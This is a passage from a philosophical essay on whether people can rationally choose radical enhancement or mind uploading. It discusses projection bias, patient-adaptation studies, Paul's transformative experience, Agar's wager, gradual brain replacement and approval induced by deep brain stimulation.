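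Projection bias would explain the gap if healthy people underestimate how far they would adapt. Another possible explanation is the focusing illusion, in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Someone imagining dialysis thinks about the machine and forgets that patients also watch television and see their grandchildren. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tested both ideas in 2003. Getting healthy people to think carefully about adaptation could move their estimates closer to the patients' ratings. But trying to widen their attention to the rest of a patient's life lowered the estimates, the opposite of what the focusing illusion predicts.

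A fuller description of the condition can have the same unhelpful effect. *Impact of Disgust on Intentions to Undergo Colorectal Surgery* tested this on 319 people who imagined having bowel cancer and being offered surgery. Those given detailed information and pictures about caring for a stoma, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, were less willing to have the operation. A clinic that showed Ruth photographs of the server room might put her off in the same way without helping her predict how she would feel after a year.

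Outsiders don't always take too gloomy a view, though. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people with chronic pain rated it as worse than people without it did. They had suspected that healthy people would underestimate conditions with no outward sign. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn’s disease* reports that patients with this bowel disorder valued its mild states more highly than the public did, but not its severe ones.

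Locked-in syndrome leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarises a survey of 65 people with the syndrome, published by Bruno and colleagues in 2011. Seventy-two per cent said they were happy, and 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, a review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), notes that relatives and carers tend to assume a lower quality of life than patients report. They know the facts of the condition well, so ignorance of what it involves is unlikely to explain the difference.

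Other answers in the same survey were less positive. Only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they thought important, and 58 per cent would not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 per cent were happy and did not want resuscitation. They may have feared that a cardiac arrest would leave them worse off. They may also have been content from day to day without thinking that their lives were worth prolonging, in which case a happiness score would be a poor measure of later endorsement.

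### Whether the changed person is the better judge

We need to know whether the patients' higher ratings reflect better lives before we conclude that patients, rather than healthy people, are right about these conditions. If patients are right, we should also trust uploads over people who have never been uploaded, as step 5 of the argument requires.

Patients' higher ratings of their own condition may partly reflect a different use of the scale. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, point out that respondents have to interpret a rating scale as well as judge the condition. A dialysis patient who has spent months among very sick people may rate her own condition 7 out of 10 when she would once have rated it 4, even though it has not improved. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the gap between patients' ratings and other people's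 widened when researchers made the scales more precise.

Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, tested the idea on 44 Dutch patients with recent spinal cord injuries. The patients rated their health by marking a line between death and perfect health, and by the time trade-off, in which they said how much of their remaining life they would give up to spend the rest in perfect health. Someone who would trade 20 years in her current condition for 16 healthy years values that condition at 0.8. A year is the same length for everybody, so the time trade-off should leave less room for reinterpreting the scale.

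The two methods gave different results. On the line, the patients began at 0.60 and predicted that they would reach 0.76 after leaving the rehabilitation centre, but reached only 0.65. On the time trade-off, they began at 0.43, predicted 0.61 and reached 0.69. The difference between 0.61 and 0.69 was not statistically significant, and Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout conclude that the patients foresaw their adaptation and that changes in how they used the line had distorted the other result. But a real error of that size could easily fail to reach significance in a sample of 44, and an underestimate is what projection bias would produce. The patients had also been injured about eleven weeks before the study began, so they already knew much more about their condition than an observer would.

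The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. A survey of locked-in patients can include only those who have survived, can communicate and are willing to take part. If half the patients had not answered, and all of those were unhappy, the share who were happy would fall from 72 to 36 per cent. This assumption is extreme, but people in despair may well be less likely to answer. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013. Nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, but anyone who died in those six years could not report a decline. Surveys of uploads would have the same problem if unhappy uploads could switch themselves off.

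We could avoid some of these difficulties by asking people who have lived in both conditions and are now back where they started. People whose colostomies have been reversed are in this position. A colostomy brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, usually to empty into a bag. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public. They used the time trade-off, so differences in how people use a rating scale are unlikely to explain the findings.

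Current patients valued life with a colostomy at 0.84, where 1 is perfect health, while former patients valued it at 0.64 and the public at 0.63, according to figures collected in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* (Jeong and Cairns, 2016). With 20 years to live, a typical current patient would give up about three of them for perfect health, and a typical former patient about seven. The former patients had lived with a colostomy, yet their answers almost matched those of people who had only imagined it.

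Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients don't accurately remember what life with a colostomy was like, and instead apply a theory of how it must have affected them. If so, the current patients are the better guide. But the former patients could also be right about their own experience. Loewenstein and colleagues observe that people adapt less well when they don't know whether a situation is permanent, and someone waiting for a reversal may never have adapted to the colostomy. Current patients also have a motive to make the best of a condition they can't leave. The study compared different people at one point in time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

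The two groups of patients pass Glover's symmetry test in one respect, because on average both would give up some years of life for perfect health. But they disagree about how many, and this could decide which treatment a patient should choose. Suppose she can have ten years with a colostomy or seven in perfect health. If a year with a colostomy is worth 0.84 healthy years, the ten years are worth 8.4 and she should take them. If it is worth 0.64, they are worth 6.4 and she should take the seven.

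Experience may not settle the question of uploading. Even if uploads could return to biological bodies, and those who returned thought poorly of life as an upload, we wouldn't know whether they had disliked it at the time or were judging it by tastes they had regained.

Projection bias may also affect what Ruth says a year after her upload. Loewenstein and colleagues apply their formula only to predictions, but suppose it also applies to looking back. Say her old life was worth 9 by the tastes she had while living it, and is worth 3 by her tastes as an upload. With a at 0.6, she will look back and value it at 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4. Her new life is worth 12 to her, so uploading seems to have gained her 6.6. If we value each life by the tastes she had at the time, and assume that the two sets of tastes can share a scale, the gain is only 3. Ruth probably knows better than any observer how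 much she likes being an upload. But when she calls uploading "the best decision of my life", she is comparing her new life with her old one, and she may be misjudging the old one just as she once misjudged life as an upload.

### From losses to gains

Most of this evidence is about people who lost something, adapted, and found the loss less bad than they had feared. Radical enhancement is supposed to add to what people can do, so people who adapt to it should find it less good than they had hoped.

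Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later with and without a new kidney. Those who got a transplant reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't reported a higher one. Assistant professors made a similar mistake when they expected getting or being refused tenure to affect their happiness more than former assistant professors said it had.

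Enthusiasts for enhancement may therefore be overestimating its benefits. If greater intelligence is worth 12 to someone by her present tastes but only 4 once she takes it for granted, and a, the weight she gives her present tastes, is 0.6, she will predict 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.8, more than double what she will get. However, the transplant result can be doubted for the same reason as other ratings. A recipient may feel much better and yet give herself a lower rating because her idea of good health has risen, as seems to have happened with the spinal patients who marked a line.

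A transplant also restores an ability that most people have, and many of those waiting for one can remember being healthy. Nobody can remember having an intelligence far beyond the human range, and parts of that experience may be impossible to convey by description. People with new abilities may also develop new tastes, as someone who learns to read music may come to love scores that used to be meaningless to her. In that case observers would underestimate the gain, as Ruth did when she predicted 6 and the true figure was 12. We can't use the formula to work out which of these to expect, because it describes how people mispredict a change in taste, and we have to know from elsewhere what the change will be.

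Getting used to a gain can also make people unwilling to give it up, even when it no longer makes them happier. Loewenstein and colleagues describe this in a model of habits, in which a person's enjoyment depends on how far her consumption exceeds what she is used to. Apply this to a mental ability that rises from 100 to 150. At first the person enjoys the extra 50 points, but once she is used to 150 she is back where she started. If someone then offers to return her to 100, she faces a drop of 50 points, and she will refuse. An enhanced person's refusal to go back is therefore weak evidence that enhancement made her life better. (Whether we should discount her preference because it has adapted to her situation is a separate, moral question.)

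Projection bias also affects people at the moment of choice. Their view of an option varies from day to day, and they give too much weight to how they feel on the day. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people who have many chances to buy something, and can't easily undo the purchase, will on average buy too much. Suppose life as an upload would be worth 5 to Ruth on average, her present life is worth 6, and the clinic is open every day. On an ordinary day she predicts 5 and stays at home. One morning, after a bad night and a cheerful call from her brother, being an upload seems worth 8. If she gives that morning's view a weight of 0.6, she predicts 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8, and she signs the form because this is more than 6.

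## Experiences that cannot be known in advance

Someone who knows about projection bias can try to correct her forecast for it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices a person can't make such a forecast at all, because she can't know what the result would be like for her until she has lived through it.

### Paul's argument

Paul's best-known example comes from *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you could become a vampire, painlessly but permanently. You would be immortal, strong and elegant, and you would have intense new sensations, but you would have to drink blood and avoid sunlight. All your friends, whose lives and interests were like yours, have already become vampires, and they love it. In a version on Oxford University Press's blog, they say things like "I'd never go back, even if I could", but they can't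 explain why to a human.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it. The usual illustration is Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who learns all about colour inside a black-and-white room and finds out what red looks like only when she leaves. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences or her sense of who she is. Paul is interested in experiences that are transformative in both ways. Becoming a vampire would be, and she thinks having a first child usually is too.

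Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. To choose rationally between options, a person needs a value for each possible outcome.
2. In many personal choices, an outcome's value depends largely on what it would be like for her to live through it.
3. She can't know what a transformative experience is like before she has it.
4. So she can't assign a value to an outcome that includes one.
5. So she can't rationally choose or refuse it by comparing values.

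This differs from ordinary uncertainty. Someone who bets $100 for an even chance of winning $105 doesn't know whether she will win, but she knows what winning and losing are worth. The future vampire doesn't know what her outcome is worth, even though she knows exactly what will happen to her. A more cautious rule than maximising expected utility, such as picking the option with the least bad worst outcome, won't help her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that any such rule also requires values for the outcomes.

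You can't know in advance how much you would like being a vampire, so Paul proposes deciding by whether you want to find out. If you do, you can rationally accept for the sake of discovering who you will become. To refuse rationally, you must prefer not to find out. *Choosing to be changed* (McQueen 2017) illustrates this with Julia, a doctor from a small English town who may volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't foresee what it would be like or how it would change her, but if she values that sort of discovery, she has a reason to go.

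McQueen objects that discovering what an experience is like is often a poor reason to choose it. People affected by a choice can expect a better justification than curiosity, and Julia's commitments as a doctor may give her a reason to go regardless of what it feels like. Paul accepts that people can have other reasons, but she claims that someone who wants to decide based on what her future will be like can rely only on the value of discovery.

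Someone who becomes a vampire for the sake of discovery may hate it and be stuck with it forever. To decide that finding out is worth the risk, she needs some idea of how bad the result could be, which Paul says she lacks. In any case, Ruth at eighty wants to be able to follow a conversation, not to discover what a new kind of experience is like.

### Enhancement and informed consent

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, use Paul's argument to show that a rational choice may be impossible for some enhancements, at least if "rational" means choosing what best serves one's own values. This challenges advocates of enhancement, who usually present it as the rational thing to do. The three main cases are a dramatic increase in intelligence, say to an IQ of 500; moral enhancement that would make people care about all of humanity as they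 now care about those close to them; and a hive mind, in which several brains would join to think as one.

In each case, they argue, more research could not supply the missing knowledge, because an unenhanced person cannot conceive of the result. They contrast this with losing a limb, which may also be transformative, but researchers have interviewed many people who have been through it.

Lyreskog and McKeown compare the chooser to a game show contestant who must pick one of two boxes. One is orange and fluffy, the other is purple and shiny, and one contains much more money. The boxes' appearance doesn't help her work out which one that is, so she can't say that she *should* pick the purple one. But it would be odd to call her irrational for picking it. She has no reason to prefer either box, which is different from having a reason to leave both.

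People who refuse face the same ignorance. Lyreskog and McKeown suggest that someone who declines an enhancement is better placed, because she knows her present life and how much she values it, though they acknowledge that this is disputable. But if Ruth has no idea what life as an upload would be worth, she can't tell which life is better just from knowing that her present one is worth 8. So if their argument works, it undermines confident refusal as much as confident acceptance.

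Lyreskog and McKeown doubt that governments should ban these enhancements on the grounds that nobody can give informed consent to them, since we don't think anyone should ban parenthood or trips to the moon. They want people to make such decisions with organised support, like that offered by parents' groups and by shared decision-making schemes for people with dementia.

Informed consent in medicine also requires less knowledge than Paul's argument does. A surgeon can tell a blind patient how often an operation to restore sight fails without being able to tell him what seeing is like. But the first people to try a radical enhancement would not even have a known failure rate, and they could not consult anyone who had been through it.

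### Treating the unknown value as a risk

Paul's critics mostly deny that we are as ignorant as she claims. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, argues that a person can treat her own future utility like any other unknown quantity. Decision theorists normally list the ways the world might be, such as a coin landing heads or tails. Pettigrew divides each of these further, according to the value the person might turn out to place on the outcome. The person then needs only a probability for each value, which she can get from evidence.

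Suppose a survey finds that 70 per cent of parents place a high value on being a parent and 30 per cent a low one. If the high value is 10, the low value is −5 and staying childless is worth 4, parenthood has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. On these figures, someone with no other evidence should have a child.

Paul objects that a person who decides in this way isn't being true to herself, because she replaces her own reactions with other people's. Pettigrew replies that she is using their answers to find out about herself. If she learned that the parents in the survey had very different tastes from her own in everything else, she would stop relying on their answers. This seems right, and it shows how important it is to ask the right people. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example by the philosopher Sarah Moss, in which half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous,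 but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she will be in can't simply assume a 50 per cent chance.

There are so many parents that she can probably find some who resemble her in most respects. Nobody has yet become superintelligent, so for that choice Pettigrew's method needs probabilities that no survey can supply. The answer then depends on guesses. Say a person's present life is worth 10 and superintelligence would be worth either 100 or −100 to her. She should accept if she thinks the good outcome is more than 55 per cent likely. If she guesses instead that the good outcome would be worth 1,000, she should accept at anything over 10 per cent. Pettigrew has shown that she can make a rational choice given her guesses, but the method doesn't make them any better. (His method also leaves open how to weigh her present values against her future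 ones, which is a separate problem.)

Chang (2015, *Transformative Choices*) goes further, arguing that a choice raises no special difficulty if what changes the person is a later event, such as an operation. One of her examples is Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years when surgeons partly restored his sight in 1999. He could not know beforehand how things would look to him, but he had felt thrilled, confused and frightened in the past and could estimate how likely sight was to make him feel each of these. He could also expect benefits that didn't depend on how seeing felt, such as relying less on other people.

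Chang says much the same about parenthood. She argues that prospective parents can give parenthood at least a rough value, because they have usually lived in a family, can ask parents who are similar to themselves, and can value bringing a person into the world whatever it feels like. They can know, she says, that parenthood is better than being skinned alive, for example. But someone deciding whether to have a child is comparing parenthood with staying childless, and a rough value may not be precise enough for that.

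She makes an exception for abilities that no human has ever used, and accepts that becoming a vampire may be one example. In such cases, the chooser has no similar experience to draw on, and testimony is unlikely to help much.

Uploading may not fall under this exception. If the procedure copies Ruth's brain faithfully and gives the copy a realistic simulated body, and if the copy is conscious, its life could be much like the one she already knows. Greater intelligence is harder to classify. We have all come to understand something, and the philosopher Amy Kind argues that someone with a good enough imagination can work up from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Someone might likewise work up from understanding one proof to imagining understanding a hundred at once. But Lyreskog and McKeown cite Nick Bostrom's suggestion that an enhanced person could be as far beyond us as we are beyond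 beetles. If so, imagining more of what we already have would probably tell us very little.

### Learning from those who have gone first

Once some people have taken an option, others can ask them about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's example of a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what is inside. It seems rational to look. Your vampire friends are in effect recommending such a box, and it may seem stubborn to ignore them.

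But their enthusiasm might mean either that being a vampire is wonderful by standards you already hold, or that the bite gave them a taste for blood and night-time. Paul (2019) asks how good the evidence from such friends is. We can partly check what parents say about parenthood, because they go on living among people without children, and their friends and doctors can see whether they are exhausted or depressed. Some parents also say they regret having a child, so we know that becoming a parent doesn't make everyone approve of having done so. If no vampire ever complained, we would have more reason to suspect that the bite itself makes vampires approve of being vampires.

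Lyreskog and McKeown report that many astronauts describe a profound change in outlook after seeing the Earth from space. Later astronauts had heard these accounts, and the view still changed them. Buzz Aldrin, however, found no sense of calling after his return from the moon and struggled with alcoholism for years. A future astronaut can learn from such testimony what range of reactions to expect, but not which one she will have.

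The first person to take an option has no reports from people who have already taken it. The next few have some, but only from volunteers, who may be unusual because they were willing to go first. We have long had plenty of reports about parenthood, but most radical options don't yet have even those early ones. We therefore can't yet rely on testimony to learn what these options are like, though people choosing in a hundred years might be able to.

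### What an upload's word is worth

Even a hundred years of testimony might not help someone decide whether to upload. She needs to know whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be her. A working upload, like Ruth's brother on the phone, would answer yes to both questions whether or not the answers were true, and it wouldn't be lying. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, points out that a challenged upload would go through the machine equivalent of examining its own mind and then insist, as sincerely as a machine can, that it was conscious.

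According to probability theory, a report should change our minds only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose Ruth is 80 per cent confident that uploads are conscious, and her uploaded brother says he is conscious. If he would certainly have said so whether or not he was, she should still be 80 per cent confident, and the same goes for a thousand more uploads like him. Their reports can still show her that the copying works and, if she assumes that they are conscious, whether they are bored or lonely.

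If Ruth's upload is conscious, it will know this, even though it can't prove it to anyone else, but it won't know whether it is Ruth. It will remember ticking "never" at thirty and signing the form at eighty, but a copy would remember these things even if Ruth were still alive. So the upload is no better placed than an observer to say whether she survived. Step 5, the claim that the later judgement is better placed than the present one, clearly fails here.

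Agar imagines an experiment to test whether uploads are conscious. Surgeons replace the part of a patient's brain that does arithmetic with a chip, then ask her whether she is conscious of multiplying 5 by 5. She may say yes only because the answer, 25, has reached the rest of her brain, which is still conscious. The test therefore can't distinguish a chip that consciously multiplies from one that only passes on the result.

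A better theory of consciousness might help, and Ruth may have one at eighty that she didn't have at thirty. Agar is doubtful. He says philosophers still take ancient Greek ideas about consciousness seriously, despite having far better tools for studying the brain, while scientists treat Greek physics as a curiosity. Even if a better theory arrived, observers would have it as soon as choosers did.

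### Agar's wager

Agar thinks this uncertainty is enough to make uploading irrational for almost everyone. He names the two sides of his wager after Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects people to upload and become vastly more intelligent, and John Searle, a philosopher who argues that computers only manipulate symbols and can't think. The wager assumes that uploading destroys the brain.

| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is the same person | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
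|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with enhancements that leave your brain intact, but miss the larger ones | You live, with the same enhancements, and avoid death |
| Upload | You live longer, free of disease and far more intelligent | You are dead, and a machine that isn't conscious has replaced you |

Agar says that even someone who is 80 per cent confident in Kurzweil's view shouldn't upload, because a 20 per cent chance of death is too high. He predicts that most people offered the choice will see this and refuse, though he accepts that some will upload anyway, since people do many irrational things.

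The figures matter more than Agar allows. He models his wager on Pascal's, which promises an infinite reward for believing in God, so even a tiny chance that God exists is enough to justify belief. The payoffs in Agar's table are all finite, so the better choice depends on their sizes and on the chance of survival. Suppose refusing is worth 10 and death is worth 0. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, uploading is the better bet if success is worth more than 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5. At 99 per cent, success has to be worth only a little over 10.1.

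So Agar needs to show that a successful upload would gain very little. He argues that enhancement, like money, brings diminishing returns. Few people would swap a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, although the average winnings are the same. Modest enhancements would already give people long lives, good health and an easy way to learn languages, and we have few desires that only a vast intellect could satisfy. It might even destroy some of our desires, and a parent would be as horrified to learn that she will stop caring about her children as to learn that she won't be able to protect them.

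If that last worry is correct, success could be worth less than 10, and nobody should upload even if they were certain to survive. The argument also measures success by the desires people have before they upload. Agar admits that someone who was already superintelligent would be more impressed by the larger enhancements, but says we can't choose from that person's standpoint.

The value of refusing is also uncertain. Agar assumes that people will be healthy when someone offers to upload them, because medicine will probably learn to extend life indefinitely before anyone can copy a brain. He accepts that if uploading comes first, it could be rational for some people who are terminally ill. Ruth isn't dying, but she is losing her memory. If her remaining years are worth only 2 and she is 80 per cent confident that uploading will succeed, she should upload so long as success is worth more than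 2.5. The example of the London cancer patients who would accept harsh chemotherapy for a 1 per cent chance of cure suggests that people in her position may well choose to upload.

The wager also leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is somebody else, in which case the original person is just as dead. Say Ruth is 80 per cent confident that the upload will be conscious and, if it is, 70 per cent confident that it will be her. Her chance of surviving is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent. If her present life is worth 10, success must now be worth about 17.9 for the wager to break even.

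### Replacing the brain gradually

One response is to make the procedure safer. Chalmers believes gradual uploading is the safest method and is reasonably confident that a person would survive it. His reasons concern both identity and consciousness.

On identity, he first considers a clinic that scans a man called Dave without harming him and starts up a digital copy. It seems natural to say that Dave is the man who walks out and the copy is someone else. If so, it is hard to see how destroying Dave's brain could make the copy Dave.

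Chalmers then supposes that the clinic replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month. If he doesn't die in any of them, he is still alive after 100 months, when his brain is wholly artificial. The clinic could also replace his brain over days, minutes or seconds, and it isn't obvious why replacing it all at once should be different.

Chalmers argues that if Dave dies gradually, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be killing us too. Philosophers' answers to the related question of whether a person survives teletransportation depend heavily on their theory of identity. In the 2009 survey, 67 per cent of those who tie identity to psychological continuity thought that the traveller survives, compared with 12 per cent of those who tie it to the body or brain.

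Chalmers considers what could happen to Dave's conscious experience during those 100 months. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even part of one, would have to switch it off. If it faded, Dave would at some stage see in black and white, say, while sincerely describing colours. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person could be so out of touch with his own experience. He concludes that Dave's consciousness most likely stays as it was.

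Agar thinks this kind of fading could really happen. He compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's tend to learn they are losing abilities when they fail at something they used to manage. If Searle is right, someone undergoing gradual replacement would be losing her mind in a similar way, but the chips would do each task for her, so she would never fail at one and never find out.

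Chalmers has the stronger position if our beliefs about our experience are closely tied to the experience itself. But Dave's failure to notice a change isn't evidence that they are. The artificial parts copy whatever his brain does, including noticing and reporting changes, so he would report no change either way.

Turner and Schneider are more cautious in *Could You Merge With AI* (2020). They imagine a product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They point out that if a person is essentially her brain, Merge kills her however slowly it works. If she is instead her memories and personality, a radical enhancement might still end her life by changing them too much. They provisionally advise people to choose biological enhancements over any that replace the brain's material.

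Gradual uploading improves the odds in Agar's wager. If it removed all doubt about identity, Ruth's chance of surviving would rise from 56 to 80 per cent. It would do less to reduce her doubt about consciousness. Going in small steps, as Blackford recommends, usually lets people stop when something goes wrong. But if Ruth's experience were fading, neither she, her doctors nor her brother would have any sign of it.

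## Technologies that alter the person who judges

If Ruth had a knee operation, she would judge the result with the same mind that had agreed to it. A brain implant that raised her intelligence would alter the faculties she later used to judge the implant, and uploading would replace her whole brain. Other big decisions change people too, and a new mother may stop caring about things that mattered to her a year earlier. But she has lived through most of what changed her mind, so she can look back and ask whether it gave her good reasons. An implant could change what someone approves of without giving her any such experiences to examine.

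Ruth may be glad of her implant because she now understands something she was previously too slow to understand. But the implant may also have made her glad directly, and might have done so even if it had made her life worse. In that case her approval is induced and is not evidence about whether the implant was a good idea.

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives an example of preference change without surgery. Some defenders of "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing options, say that a nudge is acceptable if the person is happy with it once he knows how it worked. Pettigrew imagines a man who is strongly opposed to adopting a child. His government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he adopts. He comes to love the child so much that, when he learns what the government did, he says he is glad. He may be right that the child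 is worth loving, but his gladness doesn't show that he was wrong to refuse before, or that the government treated him properly. Asking which desires he would prefer to have doesn't help either, because that preference has probably changed as well.

### Patients with a switch

Deep brain stimulation lets researchers question the same person with and without an intervention. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, usually to treat Parkinson's disease or another movement disorder, and a device in the chest sends a current through them. Doctors can switch the current off, and most of its effects on the mind then fade within hours.

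*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutchman who had received brain-stimulation electrodes three years earlier for advanced Parkinson's disease. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement returned, but his movement became so bad that he was bedridden. There was no usable setting in between. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) later explained that the range of usable settings had shrunk as the disease progressed.

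He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move reasonably well. His doctors judged that when he was not being stimulated he was competent to decide, so they asked him then. He chose the ward, and a psychiatric hospital admitted him under a legal commitment.

The patient chose stimulation while he was not receiving it, so the current can't have caused his choice. But this doesn't show that he approved of being manic. Meier and D’Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, take him to have given up his competence in return for relief from Parkinson's disease. The philosopher Kraemer suggests that he may have felt more authentic when stimulated, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* objects that this is her interpretation and doesn't rest on his own testimony. He was also bedridden when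 he chose, so he was hardly in a neutral position to compare the two lives.

Drugs can change what people want. Dopamine agonists, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine and treat Parkinson's disease, lead some patients to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively. The compulsion usually fades when doctors reduce the dose. Brain stimulation occasionally has similar effects. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after his operation, attacked hospital staff and his own family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the current.

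Someone can have an induced urge without approving of it. A gambler who hates his gambling can still tell his doctor that something is wrong, but a patient who is content with the change may never complain. One woman felt very happy with brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder even though her symptoms had not improved, and her psychiatrist stopped the treatment. Her happiness may have been valuable in itself, but it was not evidence that the treatment worked.

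### How often stimulation changes people

Ethicists may have made too much of such cases. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, reviewed more than 1,535 articles and concluded that their field had come to accept without challenge that deep brain stimulation changes personality. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams* agrees that a large theoretical literature rests on little data, and warns that it may frighten patients unnecessarily. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that the concern was exaggerated but not baseless.

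Parkinson's disease itself can alter mood, personality and thinking, so a patient who changes after deep brain stimulation might have changed without it. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, a 2021 review, lists three ways stimulation could plausibly contribute. The current may reach circuits for thought and emotion, which lie next to the movement circuits that surgeons target. Living with a device in the brain may unsettle a patient's sense of identity. Patients' jobs and relationships may also change once they can move better. Only the first of these would bypass the patient's own experience in the way that makes later approval suspect.

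*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how common such changes are. Before surgery, patients at the Cleveland Clinic named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as kindness or a sense of humour. They and their care partners, mostly spouses, then rated how strongly the patient showed each one before surgery and six and twelve months after it. Forty-nine pairs completed the study, and on average the ratings rose. Twenty-three patients reported a substantial increase in at least one characteristic, and four reported a substantial loss.

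The patients' values before the operation were the standard for judging the results, so a change in what they valued could not by itself make the results look good. Such a change could still have affected how the patients rated themselves, so the partners' ratings matter. The partners also reported substantial losses in four patients, but the kinds of loss differed slightly. One partner reported a decline in traits such as kindness and another a decline in traits such as cheerfulness, neither of which any patient reported.

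Other studies have found larger disagreements. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, patients, carers and clinicians rated the patients' personality similarly before surgery. Afterwards, the carers and clinicians saw a deterioration, and families noticed more apathy and disinhibition, but the patients' ratings of themselves hardly changed. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 deep brain stimulation patients and their close relatives to look back, typically after about four years. Patients tended to say they had become more agreeable, and relatives tended to say the opposite.

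These people were recalling changes over several years of a progressive disease, and there was no untreated group for comparison, so we can't conclude that the stimulation caused the changes. Relatives also have biases. A wife may describe her husband as less agreeable because he no longer needs her help and has started to argue. But if a treatment does make someone apathetic, he may not care enough to notice.

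Most patients, then, don't seem to lose what they value, at least in the first year. That is reassuring about a treatment designed to leave the personality alone, but less so about intelligence augmentation, which would alter thinking on purpose.

### Asking with the intervention switched off

We could test whether Ruth's implant induced her approval of it by switching it off and asking her again. Meier and D'Sa recommend this for patients with brain stimulators who face other medical decisions. They imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease who also has bowel cancer. She is in low spirits with her stimulator on and refuses a long operation that might remove the cancer. When it is switched off, she feels able to cope and wants the operation. She understands her options equally well both times.

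When the patient gives the same answer with the stimulator on and off, Meier and D'Sa see no need to investigate further. When her answers differ, doctors could follow the one she gives in her usual state, her latest, or her earliest. They could also record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other, or redesign the treatment until she accepts it in both. Showing her the reasons seems the most useful way to detect approval caused by the stimulation, but she must always read them with the stimulator on or off, so she has no neutral state in which to compare them. She may also be unable to tell the effects of the stimulation from her own reasoning.

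If Ruth approves of her augmentation both with the implant on and with it off, that agreement would be good evidence, because the implant's present effect on her mood can't explain her approval when it is off. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, since with the implant off she might reject it only because she can no longer follow the thoughts that had persuaded her. The Dutch doctors listened to their patient with the current off because he was competent then. English law counts a patient as competent if she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. Ruth would probably do all of this better with the implant on, so the same principle would favour her judgement then. But competence doesn't rule out induced approval, since she could weigh information very well using values that the implant had given her.

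Some effects also remain after the intervention stops. Timmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, questioned people before and after they took psychedelic drugs. On average, the participants moved away from materialism, the view that everything is physical, and towards panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. These shifts lasted at least six months. The participants may have learned something, or the drugs may have left a lasting bias, and we can't find out which by waiting for the drugs to wear off. Meier and D'Sa likewise warn that some effects of brain stimulation may eventually become impossible to reverse fully.

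Destructive uploading leaves no brain to go back to. If the scan left Ruth's brain intact, we could ask the original Ruth, but she would not have lived as an upload. The test becomes easier to apply to further changes once she is an upload. Bostrom mentions in *Transhumanist Values* (2003) that uploads could make backup copies of themselves. If Ruth's upload wanted to raise its intelligence, technicians could save a copy first, then start that copy a year later and show it what had happened. The copy would be an unchanged judge with a full record of the change. But it might also be a second person, whom nobody could simply switch off afterwards.

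### Whether different people come to agree

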